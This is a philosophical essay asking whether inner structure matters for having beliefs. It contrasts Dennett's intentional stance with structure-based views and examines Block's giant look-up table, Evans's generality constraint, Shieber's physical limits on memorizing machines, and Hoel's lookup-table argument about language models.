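# Does Inner Structure Matter for Having Beliefs? Look-up Tables, Statistical Learners and Neural Networks

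## What is in dispute, and the two tests put to each system

In philosophy, intentionality is the property of being about something. The belief that there is milk in the fridge is about the milk and the fridge, and a wish for rain is about rain, but a pebble is not about anything. Intentionality covers far more than acting on purpose, though the word looks like "intention". Suppose Ana goes to the kitchen, and a colleague explains that she wants coffee and thinks there is milk in the fridge. The colleague has given an intentional description of Ana, which describes her as believing and wanting and leaves out her nerves and muscles. Describing someone as judging or as grasping a concept is also giving an intentional description.

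People often describe one another in this way and mostly agree. They agree less when the subject is an infant, an animal or a machine, and philosophers of mind have long disputed what would make the description true. On the behaviour-only view, whether a system deserves intentional description depends only on its actual and possible behaviour. On the structure view, it also depends on how the system produces that behaviour, so two systems could act alike in every situation even though only one has beliefs. Philosophers have debated this with examples such as thermostats, children and imaginary machines, and later with artificial neural networks (computing systems of many simple connected units that learn from examples), which include today's language models.

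*True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) argues that belief is an objective matter, but that only someone who uses a certain method of prediction can see it, and only the success of the method can confirm it. Dennett thought it a mistake to choose between two ways of thinking about belief. On the first, having a belief is like having a virus. Either you believe there is milk in the fridge or you do not, and a good enough physiologist could in principle find out which from the state of your brain, even if you kept quiet or lied. The second seems to fit other cases better. A man in a bar once telephoned a biologist to settle a bet, and swore when he heard that rabbits are not birds. Whether he really believed that they were seems more like the question whether somebody has style, which depends a good deal on who is judging and why.

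### Dennett's intentional stance

Dennett compares three methods of prediction. The physical stance means working out what a thing will do from its material make-up and the laws of physics. A cook does this, roughly, when predicting what will happen to a pot left too long on the burner. The design stance means ignoring the material and assuming that the thing will work as designed. Most people can tell when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it contains a spring or a battery, but this method fails if someone fills the clock with liquid helium. The intentional stance is for cases where even predicting from the design is impractical.

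To apply it, one treats the thing as a rational agent, works out which beliefs and desires it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose, and predicts that it will act to further those desires in light of those beliefs. As a rule of thumb, one assumes that the agent believes every truth that is relevant to its interests and available from its experience. Ana put a carton in the fridge this morning, so she believes it is there. One also assumes that the agent has basic desires, which need no further reason (survival, food, comfort, freedom from pain), and that it desires whatever it takes to be a means to them. So if Ana wants what is in the carton, one predicts that she will go to the fridge.

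False beliefs need a separate explanation. If someone drank the milk at noon, Ana is wrong, but her error depends on many true beliefs, such as that she bought milk, that this is the fridge, and that cartons usually stay where one puts them. The predictor also assumes that the agent is rational. They start by supposing that it believes everything that follows from its beliefs and never believes a contradiction, then weaken that assumption where the agent falls short of it. Anyone who takes up the stance is therefore always comparing the agent with what it ought to think.

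Dennett's intentional stance often yields predictions about people, animals and chess computers that no other practicable method would. It can also be applied to a lectern, which one could describe as a rational agent that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. This might seem to imply that furniture has beliefs, but Dennett replies that nobody gains a prediction from the description, since everyone already knew that the lectern would not move.

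Dennett credits Robert Nozick with the objection that beings who could compute the path of every particle would not need the intentional stance, and that we would be to them what thermostats are to engineers. Dennett replies with the example of a stockbroker who orders 500 shares of General Motors. Martians with perfect physics could predict the motion of his finger on the dial and every vibration of his vocal cords. But unless they also took up the stance, they would miss a pattern that is there whether or not anyone looks for it, namely that countless other motions, by countless other people, would have had the same effect on the market. Similarly, nobody understands an engine without seeing that a variety of devices could screw into the spark-plug socket and do the job.

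On Dennett's view, inner structure does not matter because the pattern that makes a belief ascription true can be shared by different bodies and by different ways of carrying out the same action. The intentional stance is powerful because it leaves those details out. He concludes that being a system whose behaviour the stance reliably predicts is "all there is to being a true believer".

Dennett's own statements are inconsistent about how real this makes beliefs. His 1981 essay calls belief perfectly objective, but his book *The Intentional Stance* (1987) treats the stance as essentially a heuristic. According to Fodor and Lepore's critical reply, *Is Intentional Ascription Intrinsically Normative?*, the book's closing piece sketches an emerging consensus that, strictly speaking, there are no beliefs, only an indispensable way of talking. The difference matters less for the dispute about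 structure, because on both accounts nothing inside the head makes the description correct.

Yet Dennett thought there were limits on what a believer could have inside. One might say that a thermostat believes the room is too cold, but it has no concept of heat. With a different sensor and switch, the same mechanism could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so the most one can say is that it takes some A to be too F. Dennett then imagines a thermostat that can also see shivering occupants, hear, know enough geography to conclude that Winnipeg is cold in December, choose the boiler fuel and check the weather stripping. Each addition reduces the number of other jobs the device could do unchanged, until in practice only one interpretation of its inner states fits. The additions also require vast complications inside, so the behavioural standard imposes, in Dennett's words,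 a "severe constraint on the internal constitution of a genuine believer". But this is an engineering constraint, because his definition of a believer does not mention the complications, which a device needs in order to behave like one.

### Three strengths of the structure view

The mildest version of the structure view only rules out beliefs in systems whose behavior has certain inner causes. The usual example is a table imagined by the philosopher Ned Block, which has a ready-made output for every possible input. Someone can deny that such a table has beliefs, whatever it does, without having a theory of what a believer should contain.

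A stronger version requires a certain computational organisation. For instance, the system must have one capacity for thinking of a particular thing and a separate capacity for thinking of a feature, and must be able to use each in other combinations. Nerve cells, chips or anything else may implement these capacities. In *Are There Different Kinds of Content?*, Heck attributes a requirement of this kind to the philosophers Gareth Evans and John McDowell. On their view, grasping the concept *horse* requires an ability that partly explains why one can think the various things one thinks about horses, and merely being able to think those things is not enough.

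The most demanding version requires symbols. It is modelled on the language of thought, a hypothesis that Jerry Fodor made famous. *Generalized generality and non-propositional attitudes* (Grzankowski 2022) explains that, on this hypothesis, to think that Sally is tall is to produce a sentence in the head. One part of the sentence refers to Sally, another stands for being tall, and the meaning of the whole depends on the parts and their arrangement. If thinking consists in producing such sentences, then anything that lacks them does not think. In support of this hypothesis, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, those who take concepts to be mental representations argue that structured representations explain how people can think an unbounded number of thoughts, and how a mental process can be rational and still run in a brain.

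Such grounds support a claim about how belief works in human beings. Dennett expected some watered-down version of the language of thought to prove correct, but he refused to make it a condition on everything that has beliefs. He was impressed by how quickly designs for versatile systems grow in complexity. Adding ten per cent more inputs, or more words to recognise, can increase the internal complexity by orders of magnitude. The brain has somehow avoided this problem, and a human language is the only known scheme of representation that extends without evident limit, so it is hard to see what else the brain could be using. Dennett considered this a good reason to pursue the hypothesis but not proof of it, and noted that every language-of-thought model proposed by then had run into the same problem. He thought that people who find inner sentences obvious had confused two claims. He considered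 it beyond serious doubt that the intentional stance picks out a real pattern in behaviour, but thought research had to establish whether a pattern of the same shape exists in the brain and produces the behaviour.

### Same answers by different methods

Both sides can agree that past behaviour alone does little to settle whether a system has beliefs. Two pupils may have answered the same five questions correctly, one of them by memorising the answers, and a sixth question will reveal the difference. The behaviour-only view therefore has to consider possible behaviour too, including everything a system would do in situations that never arise.

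Two systems can give the same answers through different inner workings. Berkeley, in *Connectionism Reconsidered*, uses the example of multiplication. School pupils multiply digit by digit and carry. Pocket calculators, he writes, use multiplication *à la russe*, a method of halving and doubling that is easier to build into circuits. To multiply 13 by 24, this method halves 13 repeatedly, dropping the remainders (13, 6, 3, 1), doubles 24 as many times (24, 48, 96, 192), and adds the doubled figures paired with odd numbers: 24 + 96 + 192 = 312. The user cannot tell from the result which method the machine followed. Following Zenon Pylyshyn, Berkeley calls two systems weakly equivalent if they give the same outputs for the same inputs, and strongly equivalent if they also run the same algorithm. He adds that systems which are only weakly equivalent will most likely differ in other behaviour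 that nobody designed into them. Mistakes are an obvious place to look for such differences. A pupil who forgets to carry in 13 times 4 gets 42 instead of 52, whereas a machine that lost a needed row in the sum above would fall short by 24, 96 or 192.

Structure has an evidential role if knowing how a system works only helps us tell what it would do. For example, anyone who knows that the calculator halves and doubles can predict its mistakes before seeing any. Structure has a constitutive role if having beliefs partly consists in having the right workings. The workings would then still matter when comparing two systems whose behaviour matched completely, including their mistakes. Everyone can accept the evidential role, and Dennett's remarks on inner constitution are consistent with it. A complicated interior is good evidence that a system has beliefs and, as far as anyone knows, is necessary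 for building one that does. But Dennett's definition would oblige him to call a simple device a believer if it behaved like a person in every respect.

How often the constitutive role would decide a real case depends on how much counts as behaviour. Many differently built systems match if only their answers count, but hardly any do if delays, slips and the effects of damage count too, since a difference in structure then nearly always brings some difference in behaviour. Defenders of a constitutive role therefore tend to argue from imaginary cases, in which they can stipulate the match, and their opponents can question the value of a verdict about a system that nobody could build.

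### The generality test

Evans put forward what he called the generality constraint in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982). Clapp and Duhau, in *Varieties of the generality constraint*, go through his wording closely. If we credit someone with the thought that *a* is F, Evans held, that person must have the conceptual resources for the thought that *a* is G, for every property G of which he has a conception. Evans meant the same to hold for the objects. He placed the thought that *a* is F where two series cross: *a* is F, *b* is F, *c* is F, and so on; and *a* is F, *a* is G, *a* is H, and so on. As a schema:

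> If a thinker can think *Fa* and can think *Gb*, then the thinker can also think *Ga* and can think *Fb*.

In Grzankowski's example, someone who can think that Sally is tall and that Mary is short can also think that Sally is short and that Mary is tall. She need not believe either, because the constraint concerns which thoughts she can have.

Many systems that carry information fail this test. Evans's example was hearing. To locate a sound, the brain has to represent, in some sense, the speed of sound and the distance between the ears, but nobody infers that it could use the same machinery to represent the speed of light, or the distance between two other things. Grzankowski also mentions a hypothetical case from Davies, in which a creature has a detector for hawks diving on beetles but none for beetles diving on hawks.

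Evans explained the difference by what thinking involves. He preferred to describe a thought as a joint exercise of several distinct conceptual abilities, not as something put together out of elements. Lievers, in *The Structure of Thoughts*, quotes a fuller version, on which knowing what it is for "*a* is F" to be true results from two pieces of knowledge: an idea of the object, as one object among others from which it differs in some basic way, and a concept of the property. A person who has both pieces for "*a* is F" and both for "*b* is G" already has what they need to think "*a* is G" and "*b* is F". This account does not require inner sentences, and they would not be sufficient for it either. As Grzankowski points out, the language-of-thought hypothesis does not by itself guarantee generality. The inner language would also need a suitably general grammar.

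Philosophers disagree about how strict the test should be. Evans restricted it to predicates that suit the object, so that a thinker who grasps *Two is prime* need not be able to think *Caesar is prime*. Grzankowski sees only theory-driven reasons for such a restriction. Evans also conceded that the constraint may be an ideal which our actual thinking only approximates; a blow to the head, for example, can leave someone unable to think a particular thought. Clapp and Duhau conclude that anyone who uses the constraint has to specify what counts as being able to think something, what counts as entertaining a thought, and how many recombinations, from what range, the thinker must manage. The constraint is implausible even for normal adults if all of these standards are high, and close to trivial if they are all low. *The Generality of Particular Thought* criticizes two arguments for a strong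 version and gives a new argument for a weaker one. We therefore learn little from a report that a system satisfies the constraint unless we know how strict a version was applied.

Heck draws the most useful distinction for the dispute about structure. On the behavioural reading, the constraint only describes a pattern in what a thinker can think. The structural reading also requires an explanation for the pattern: the ability to think that *a* is F must divide into an ability to think of *a* and an ability to think of a thing as F, each distinct enough to help explain the whole. Heck grants that one can imagine a creature with the pattern but without the separate abilities, but finds it empirically implausible. If such a creature became able to think that *a* is G, Heck argues, it would be a total mystery why it could at once think that *b* is G and that *c* is G. This argument makes passing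 on the behavioural reading good evidence of passing on the structural one, though the two remain distinct. Fodor and others have used the same pattern, which they call systematicity, to object to neural networks.

Heck has a further reason for taking the parts of a thought seriously. Suppose we labelled each belief with its own ordinal number (first, second, third and so on). We could still state the generality constraint as a relation among the numbers. But there are endless such relations, most of them uninteresting, and the labels would give us no reason to expect this one to hold. If each label has one part for the object and one for the property, the constraint follows naturally. On Heck's account, we are entitled to use labels with parts only if they reflect something in the thinker that plays a causal role.

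### The normative test

The normative test rests on the idea that anything with beliefs must answer to a standard of correctness, and for beliefs the obvious standard is truth. A puddle fails this test because it cannot be mistaken. Lievers starts by assuming that a thought, whatever else it may be, is the smallest unit of content that can be true or false. In Christopher Peacocke's account of concepts, which Lievers discusses, anyone who judges that *b* is F thereby aims at the truth.

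In its weak form, the test requires only that the system can be wrong. Even a thermostat may qualify. Dennett grants its inner state a sort of meaning, with truth conditions, because it is attached to a particular boiler. If a hot lamp is placed next to the sensor, the thermostat will switch off the boiler in a freezing room. This could be described as an error about the room or as a correct reading of the air at the sensor, and the thermostat's link to the world is so thin that there is little reason to prefer either description. The improved thermostat, with its eye and ear, leaves less choice, because the sight of shivering occupants would conflict with the sensor's reading. A system must also work well enough to have a view before it can be wrong. Dennett remarks that nobody can draw the proper wiring diagram of a partly melted amplifier, and when a person seems to hold contradictory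 beliefs, the intentional stance may not settle what she believes.

In its strong form, the test requires that the system can itself recognise that it was wrong. A change of state is not enough. When a room warms up, a thermostat changes from "too cold" to "warm enough", but it was right both times. Heck describes a closer case, in which a person's mental map of Boston has an object *o* at a certain spot, but she goes there and finds *u*. She replaces *o* with *u* on the map, and either moves *o* elsewhere or leaves it out. Heck sees no reason to deny that this change is rational, and argues that we must then describe it as a change in how she takes her surroundings to be, as well as a change to the map. Still, she might revise the map without ever judging that the old one was mistaken, since somebody could have moved *o* overnight. To recognise an error, she has to hold that *o* was not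 there when she took it to be, so she must be able to think of her earlier view as a view that could be false. Andy Clark, a philosopher of cognitive science, has required this for concepts in particular. On his account, anyone who grasps a concept must be able to judge that she misapplied it earlier (normative depth, for short).

Both forms can be read behaviourally or structurally. On the behavioural reading, a system can be wrong if the best intentional description of what it does includes a false belief, such as Ana's about the milk. On the structural reading, something inside the system must carry the false content. Dennett accepts talk of inner representations, but only after the intentional stance has succeeded with an object. We then try to interpret parts of its interior as representations, according to their role in regulating its behaviour. Someone who thinks structure plays a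 constitutive role needs the opposite order, in which the inner state helps to make the description true.

On the behavioural reading, a system recognises a mistake if it withdraws the claim, reconsiders the conclusions that rested on it, and does better with the next case of the same sort. The structural reading also requires that it do these things because it has retained the earlier judgement and checked it against something. Block's table could contain the words "I was wrong about the milk" at the right place, with every suitable sequel, all entered beforehand. It would then pass on the behavioural reading but fail on the structural one, because it never compares one judgement with another.

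Neither test can settle the dispute by itself, because relying on the structural or the behavioural reading alone already assumes an answer to whether inner workings matter. Evidence from particular systems can still count against either side. If systems that pass the behavioural test nearly always have separable abilities inside, a follower of Dennett can argue that the structural reading appeals to us out of habit, because we are used to seeing the behaviour and the structure together. If some system passes without such abilities, and people who understand how it works still refuse to call it a believer, defenders of the behaviour-only view have to explain what those people are getting wrong.

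## The giant look-up table

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block imagined a machine that replies sensibly to anything one types but does almost nothing inside. He used it to argue that no pattern of behaviour, actual or possible, is enough for intelligence. *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (Shieber 2007) reports that Claude Shannon and John McCarthy had already remarked in 1956 that a machine with a ready-made response to every possible input would satisfy Alan Turing's definition of thinking without fitting our usual idea of it. In Turing's test, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine, and tries to tell which is which.

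Block uses "intelligence" to mean the possession of thought or reason, which dull people have as well as clever ones. He adds in a note that his machine has no mental states, so his conclusion applies to belief too.

### Block's repairs to the behavioural criterion

Block begins by improving the view he means to refute. In its crudest version, a system is intelligent if it passes Turing's test, so the outcome depends on the judge. Judges can be gullible. Joseph Weizenbaum's program ELIZA, about two hundred lines long, imitated a psychiatrist by looking for key words. If you told it that your father was afraid of everybody, it might ask what else came to mind when you thought of your father. Yet Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it privately. Judges can also be too strict and reject an intelligent machine because its style seems mechanical.

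Block therefore drops the judge. He supposes, for the sake of argument, that someone could define a "sensible" reply without relying on the notion of intelligence. A system would then be intelligent if it were disposed to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks, including those nobody ever makes to it. But a paralysed woman and a man who has decided to play dumb can both be intelligent without having this disposition, so Block replaces the disposition with a capacity. A disposition is roughly a long list of statements of the form "if it receives this input, it gives that output". The statements for a capacity also include internal conditions, such as that her muscles work or that he wants to cooperate.

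Some behaviourists would object that this gives too much weight to what happens inside. Block welcomes the objection because he wants to show that behaviourism fails even with this concession. Perfect actors also don't seem to be counterexamples to the repaired criterion. Someone who desperately wanted to seem in pain could fake every sign of it, but it is hard to see how anyone could fake intelligence perfectly, in reply to any question, without being intelligent.

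### How the machine picks a reply

The number of strings of sentences that a person could type in an hour is vast but finite. Block keeps only the "sensible strings", which read as a conversation in which at least one party talks sense throughout. If the interrogator starts and the two parties take turns, one sentence each, the machine's sentences are the even-numbered ones, and only those have to be sensible. Nonsense counts as a sensible reply if the interrogator asks for it.

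A large and clever team with a very large grant could in principle write out the whole list. Block expects that the team would have to imagine a specific person to be convincing, and suggests his Aunt Bertha, whose nephew has sat her down at a teletype to answer silly questions. Pruss (2024) similarly starts from a typical human, Alice, and sequences of *n* questions with *n* − 1 answers. He argues that we can know a priori that some machine could pass Turing's test.

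The interrogator starts by typing a sentence, A. The machine searches the list for all the strings that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B. The interrogator types C. The machine finds all the strings that begin with A, B and C in that order, picks one at random and prints its fourth sentence. This continues for an hour. In a variant, the team writes a single reply to each possible remark and arranges the conversations as a tree that branches wherever the interrogator has a choice, so the machine only has to follow the branches.

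A look-up table could control a robot's movements as well as typed conversation. Block asks us to imagine Martians whose eyes transmit a series of pictures made of black and white dots. At any given resolution, there are finitely many such pictures, and finitely many sequences of them that last a given time. A team could therefore list everything a robot with such eyes might see in a day, do the same for its other senses, and pair each sequence with a movement.

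Block concludes that the typing machine has the capacity that the repaired criterion requires but "has the intelligence of a toaster". He infers that the criterion is false and that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on what produces it. He adds that if Martians traded with us and made films we enjoyed, it would be chauvinism to deny them intelligence because they reasoned by a different method from ours. Block rules out only one kind of process, which makes his position the mildest version of the structure view.

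### How large the table would have to be

Suppose that the machine uses a vocabulary of 10,000 words, and that a whole exchange lasts only 100 words. Each word can be any of 10,000, so there are

> 10,000¹⁰⁰ = (10⁴)¹⁰⁰ = 10⁴⁰⁰

possible strings. The observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms. If every atom could hold one string, the list would fill 10³²⁰ universes.

Most of these strings are gibberish, and the team would strike them out, except where the gibberish comes from the interrogator, because the machine needs an answer to that too. Even if the interrogator contributes only half of the words and the team writes a single reply to each remark, 10,000⁵⁰, or 10²⁰⁰, different inputs remain.

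Block's own figures are larger because he allows a full hour. He starts from an estimate by the psychologist George Miller and colleagues that English has about 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of twenty words. He then assumes that 10¹⁵ of them also make sense, a number he admits is arbitrary. An hour's test might run to a hundred sentences, which gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings. The tree would be smaller, because it branches only at the interrogator's fifty sentences, but it would still have 10⁷⁵⁰ branches.

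### Peacocke's remotely controlled body

Christopher Peacocke described a related case in *Sense and Content* (1983). A computer on Mars uses radio to control a body that looks and moves like a human being. The computer stores a huge but finite number of conditional statements, each of which specifies what a typical human being would do in response to a given stimulus after a given history. The body therefore acts in every situation as a person would.

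Like Block's machine, this one works from a table, but its controller is also far from the body it controls. The table and the distance each give us a reason to deny that the body has beliefs, and the distance is the weaker reason. If a living brain on Mars controlled the body by radio, most of us would probably say that somebody has beliefs and that the radio link acts as her nerves, even if we were unsure where she was.

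Block's comparison with a two-way radio illustrates the other reason. A radio usually gives sensible replies if there is an intelligent person at the far end, but the capacity to reply belongs to that person, who hears the questions. The people who thought up the answers in Block's machine finished before the conversation began, so nothing the interrogator types reaches them. In Peacocke's case, signals do travel to the controller and back, but at the controller they only select a stored conditional. Moving the controller inside the skull would turn the body into Block's robot, and would presumably not give it any new beliefs. The remote control mainly affects what we are judging. Someone who judges belief by behaviour must say whether the believer is the body alone or the body together with the computer, and the body's movements are the same on either answer.

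### Sixteen drawings, or eight parts and a rule

The difference between storing an answer and composing it is easier to see in a small example. Suppose two machines produce pictures on request. Each request combines one of four names (Ana, Ben, Carla and Dev) with one of four predicates (is running, is asleep, is eating, is swimming), so there are sixteen possible requests. The first machine contains sixteen finished drawings and brings out the one whose label matches the request. The second contains four heads, four bodies and one rule, which is to put the head for the name on the body for the predicate. The two machines produce identical sets of sixteen pictures.

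Losing one item affects the two machines differently. If the drawing of Ana asleep is missing, the first machine can still draw Ana doing everything else, and everybody else asleep. If Ana's head is missing, the second machine fails at four requests, all about Ana.

| Missing item | Requests that fail, out of sixteen |
|---|---|
| One finished drawing (first machine) | 1 |
| One head (second machine) | 4 |
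| One body (second machine) | 4 |
| The rule (second machine) | 16 |

The first machine resists damage better, but it needs more storage. Adding a fifth person requires four new drawings in the first machine and one new head in the second. With 100 names and 100 predicates, the first would need 10,000 drawings, while the second would need 200 parts and the same rule. If people also ask for pairs, such as Ana running and Ben asleep, the first machine needs another 16 × 16 = 256 drawings, while the second needs only a rule for putting two figures side by side. Block's table grows so fast for the same reason.

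Both machines pass the generality test on its behavioural reading. Each can draw Ana running and Ben asleep, and also Ana asleep and Ben running. A complete table cannot fail because it already contains every recombination. On the structural reading, only the second machine passes. It uses the same part to draw Ana in all four of her pictures, and that part contributes the same thing to each. The first machine has four unconnected abilities that happen to involve the same face, so it has no ability to draw Ana that could help explain its ability to draw her running.

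The two machines also differ in what they gain from an addition. If we add a dancing body to the second machine, it can immediately draw all four people dancing. If we add a drawing of Ana dancing to the first, it gains only that picture. Heck argued in the previous section that a creature which acquired a whole row of thoughts at once would be a mystery unless its abilities came in parts. The table never acquires a whole row at once, so the argument does not apply to it. The first machine's pictures are regular because the artist could draw each face and each pose. Likewise, the table's contents are regular because Block's team must be able to think the recombinations in order to write them all down.

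A defender of the behaviour-only view could count the effects of damage as behaviour. The two machines would then behave differently, and the defender could reject the table on those grounds. Block's notion of a capacity leaves some room for this, since it covers what a system would do under various internal conditions, and he admits that he has not settled which conditions to include. But a builder could rig the first machine so that losing any drawing of Ana also disables the other three, and the two machines would then fail in the same pattern. The link between the four drawings would begin to resemble the common part that was missing, but it would play no role in producing a picture. The rigged machine would therefore pass a test based on damage without composing anything. Anyone who wants to exclude it must ask how it makes its pictures, which is a question about structure.

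### Apologies without error detection

Block's table also handles mistakes with prewritten replies. Suppose the interrogator asks for 17 times 23 and the machine prints 381. When the interrogator suggests checking, the machine prints an apology and the correct answer, 391. The team wrote the mistake into the string to make Aunt Bertha convincing, and wrote the apology at the same time.

To print the apology, the machine compared the conversation so far, letter by letter, with the openings of its stored strings. It never compared 381 with the product of two numbers. The list will also contain strings in which Aunt Bertha insists on 381 and changes the subject, which would be just as in character. The machine picks at random among the strings that fit, so whether it admits the mistake is a matter of chance.

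The table therefore passes the strong form of the normative test only on the behavioural reading, because the machine can print an apology for an error that somebody foresaw but cannot detect a real fault. If a scratch on the tape causes it to print "3Q1", hardly any stored string will fit what the interrogator says next, and the machine will probably stop.

### Can physics rule the table out?

Dennett responded to an earlier version of Block's paper at a conference in 1978. He objected that the table runs into exponential explosion, where each further step multiplies the resources required, and that artificial intelligence researchers see avoiding this as the very purpose of intelligence. He proposed amending the criterion so that a system is intelligent if it can reply sensibly without exponential explosion.

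Block first replies that the amendment concedes his point, since it places a condition on what happens inside. He also finds it unclear whether a system must avoid the explosion altogether or only postpone it. Human brains may only postpone it long enough to get through a normal life, so requiring a system to avoid it altogether could exclude us. If postponement is enough, some variant of the table might qualify. Finally, he calls the amendment ad hoc and proposes other devices that it would not exclude. One is a computer that imitates you by calculating the path of every particle in your body, which would do the same sort of calculation for a year as for an hour. This last argument is weaker, because few people share a firm intuition about such a simulation. Block told Shieber in 2002 that his own earlier remarks about a related device, which works from a theory of your psychology, went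 too far.

Shieber defends a version of the amendment. He thinks it is not ad hoc, because ruling out exponential storage is a precise way of ruling out memorised answers. He also argues that an interrogator can tell from the conversation alone whether a system meets this condition.

The first step is statistical. If you throw darts at random at a board and three quarters of them land on red, at least half of the board is probably red, and more throws make this more certain. Similarly, an interrogator who tries a random sample of conversations can infer how the system would do in the rest. If it responds sensibly in 75 per cent of her sample, then by Shieber's calculation the chance that it could manage fewer than half of all possible conversations is about one in 500 after 100 trials, and about one in 10²⁷ after 1,000.

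The second step is about storage. A table that covers a fixed share of all possible conversations has to double in size for every further bit of conversation. This gives a simple limit:

> longest test (in seconds) = log₂(bits in the store) ÷ (bits of conversation per second)

Shieber assumes five bits of information per word, since English is fairly predictable, and 200 words a minute, or about 17 bits a second. This gives around 10¹⁵⁰ conversations of 100 words, far fewer than the 10⁴⁰⁰ from the calculation with 10,000 free choices for each word. But a store that used the whole universe, with a bit in every region of the smallest size that physics seems to allow, would hold fewer than 10²⁰⁰ bits. The table could then cover conversations of only about 140 words, which take less than a minute. Even if the universe could hold 10¹²⁰⁰ bits, the limit would be only 800 words.

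*There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines* (Shieber, 2014) tightens the limit. A store the size of the universe could hold enough for 36.6 seconds of conversation, and making the universe ten times older would add 0.6 seconds. Most of that store would be useless, because a reply travelling at the speed of light would not arrive before the conversation ended. Allowing for this reduces the limit to about 27 seconds. In the accompanying calculations, Shieber also considers a store one mile in radius with a terabit in every cubic centimetre, which would be enough for 5.6 seconds. He argues that a test this short is not a Turing test.

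Block had tried to leave the physical possibility open by suggesting that matter in some region might be infinitely divisible, so that a tape of any length would fit inside a human head. Shieber replies that current physics limits the information in a region however finely its matter divides. Block also suggested a hybrid with a smaller set of trees and a bag of tricks like ELIZA's, since real people get bored, mishear and ramble. Drew McDermott's *On the Claim that a Table-Lookup Program Could Pass the Turing Test* (2014) excludes this with a ground rule that the program must be exhaustive and cannot rely on some vaguely imagined set of tricks. The rule seems fair, because our confidence that the machine is as stupid as a toaster comes from knowing everything it does, and nobody knows what the tricks would have to be.

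Shieber's argument gives good reason to infer that whatever converses sensibly for several minutes, on any topic, is composing at least some of its replies. But it supports only an evidential role for structure. Shieber grants that the table is conceivable, and that passing the test therefore does not logically guarantee intelligence. He also says that he has answered only Block's argument, and that another argument against the test might succeed.

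### Whose intelligence is it?

If the machine makes a clever pun, somebody on the team thought of it. Block says the machine therefore deserves no credit, and compares it to a man named Jones who plays two chess grandmasters at once. Jones's play looks brilliant to anyone who doesn't know that he is copying each grandmaster's moves against the other.

The same observation could be turned against Block. A critic might say that the behaviour does come from intelligence, but that the intelligence belongs to the team. A letter full of good sense is no counterexample to the view that good sense shows in what people say, and perhaps the machine is just a very long letter with an index. On this reply, we can reach the right verdict from behaviour if we consider the whole system, including the team.

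But the table could exist without any authors. Block points out in a note that it would be just as unintelligent if a cosmic accident had produced it. The machine would still print the pun, though nobody had thought of it. McDermott's second ground rule also excludes a table made by sentient beings who act out a response to every possible input, so that their thinking cannot confuse the issue. Borrowed intelligence is therefore not what disqualifies the machine. Block agrees, and says the real reason is that its processing is of the most elementary sort.

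The objection does not apply to every designed machine. If engineers build a machine that learns and solves problems by general methods, they will not have thought of its solutions themselves, and Block is willing to call its intelligence its own, just as your intelligence is your own even if your parents worked hard to develop it.

### Ben-Yami's objection and the search for a missing ability

Hanoch Ben-Yami accepts that the machine lacks intelligence but denies that its inner processes are the reason. In *Behaviorism and psychologism*, he argues that the reason is its linguistic behaviour, and that Block has therefore not shown that inner processes matter to our psychological concepts. This would be the best result for the behaviour-only view, since its defenders could then deny that the machine is intelligent without looking inside it. The argument requires that the machine would behave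 differently from a thinking person in some way.

A table written last year contains nothing about this week's war, but someone stranded on an island would not know about the war either, and Block suggests that the team simulate a castaway. A more serious difference between the typing machine and a person is that the machine never connects words with things. People who understand the word "cup" can usually fetch one or notice that it is chipped, whereas the machine only receives and produces sentences. This is a reasonable objection to the typing machine, but it does not apply to the robot, whose table covers what it sees and how it moves.

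Any particular table covers conversations only up to some time limit, and a critic might object that human conversation has no such limit. Block replies that no human being could pass a test lasting five hundred years. The critic can answer that death and boredom merely interfere with an underlying capacity that is unlimited, as Noam Chomsky holds that we have the capacity to understand sentences of any length. Block agrees. But to describe this capacity, the critic has to distinguish our language mechanisms from our memory and motives, and ask what those mechanisms would do if memory and motivation were unlimited. This is a theory of how we work inside. The critic has found a real difference between us and the table, but can state it only by giving up the view that behaviour is all that matters.

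### Is bare possibility enough?

Block's main reply to the objection that nobody could build the table is that an imaginary table is enough for his argument. He is attacking a claim about what intelligence is, and such a claim has to hold in imaginary cases as well as actual ones. An imaginary machine that meets the criterion but lacks intelligence therefore refutes the claim, even if we have no theory of intelligence to replace it.

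Block's opponent might retreat to the claim that intelligence and the capacity for sensible conversation go together only as a matter of natural law. Block then asks what explains the law. If some inner organisation produces the capacity wherever it occurs, we should identify intelligence with that organisation and not with the capacity. He adds that the laws that make the table impossible are physical laws about storage and the speed of light, which could be different while human psychology stayed the same.

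This seems right as far as it goes. Dennett says that being reliably predictable from the intentional stance is all there is to being a believer. That is a claim about what belief is, so he cannot defend it by pointing out that no real tape is long enough to hold the table. Someone who claims only that behaviour is excellent evidence of belief does not have this problem.

However, the mere possibility of the imaginary machine does not make our verdict about it reliable. Block knows that such verdicts shift easily. His critic William Lycan observed that if you were shrunk to the size of a molecule and stood inside a person's sensory cortex, the particles bouncing around you would not look like an experience either. Block therefore attributes our verdict to the extreme simplicity of the machine's processing. He says that the machine lacks a certain "richness", perhaps to do with applying general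 principles of learning and problem solving, and wishes he could say more. But the comparison with a toaster also makes us picture something small, and we have no practice in judging a device that finds the right entry among 10¹⁵⁰⁰ within seconds. The example gives some support to the idea that a believer must compute its responses, but much less to the requirement of separable abilities for objects and properties, because a system could process information richly without dividing it up in that way.

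A recent dispute about consciousness raises the same question of whether it matters that the table cannot exist. Erik Hoel imagines replacing a language model with a table that gives identical outputs. A theory based on inner workings will then make different predictions about the two, although the outward evidence is the same, so at least one prediction will conflict with that evidence. A theory based only on outputs can never conflict with it, and is trivial. Hoel concludes that no serious, testable theory could count the model as conscious. julianrdcosta, in *Any Realizable Implementation of a Sufficiently Large Lookup Table Must Be Conscious*, objects that the table for even a small model, Pythia-12b, would occupy 1.8 × 10⁹⁶⁴¹ bytes, so nobody could ever observe its behaviour. A reply below the post, evidently by Hoel, compares this objection to dismissing a hypothetical machine that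 would refute general relativity on the grounds that it is too big to build.

Hoel's argument does not carry over directly to belief. Hoel treats behaviour as evidence of something further, an experience, and considers a theory defective if it leaves no gap between the two. That assumption is natural for experience, but Dennett denies that there is any such gap between behaviour and belief. He could therefore accept what Hoel calls triviality as a description of his view. He would add that an intentional description can still fail, because its predictions may be false.

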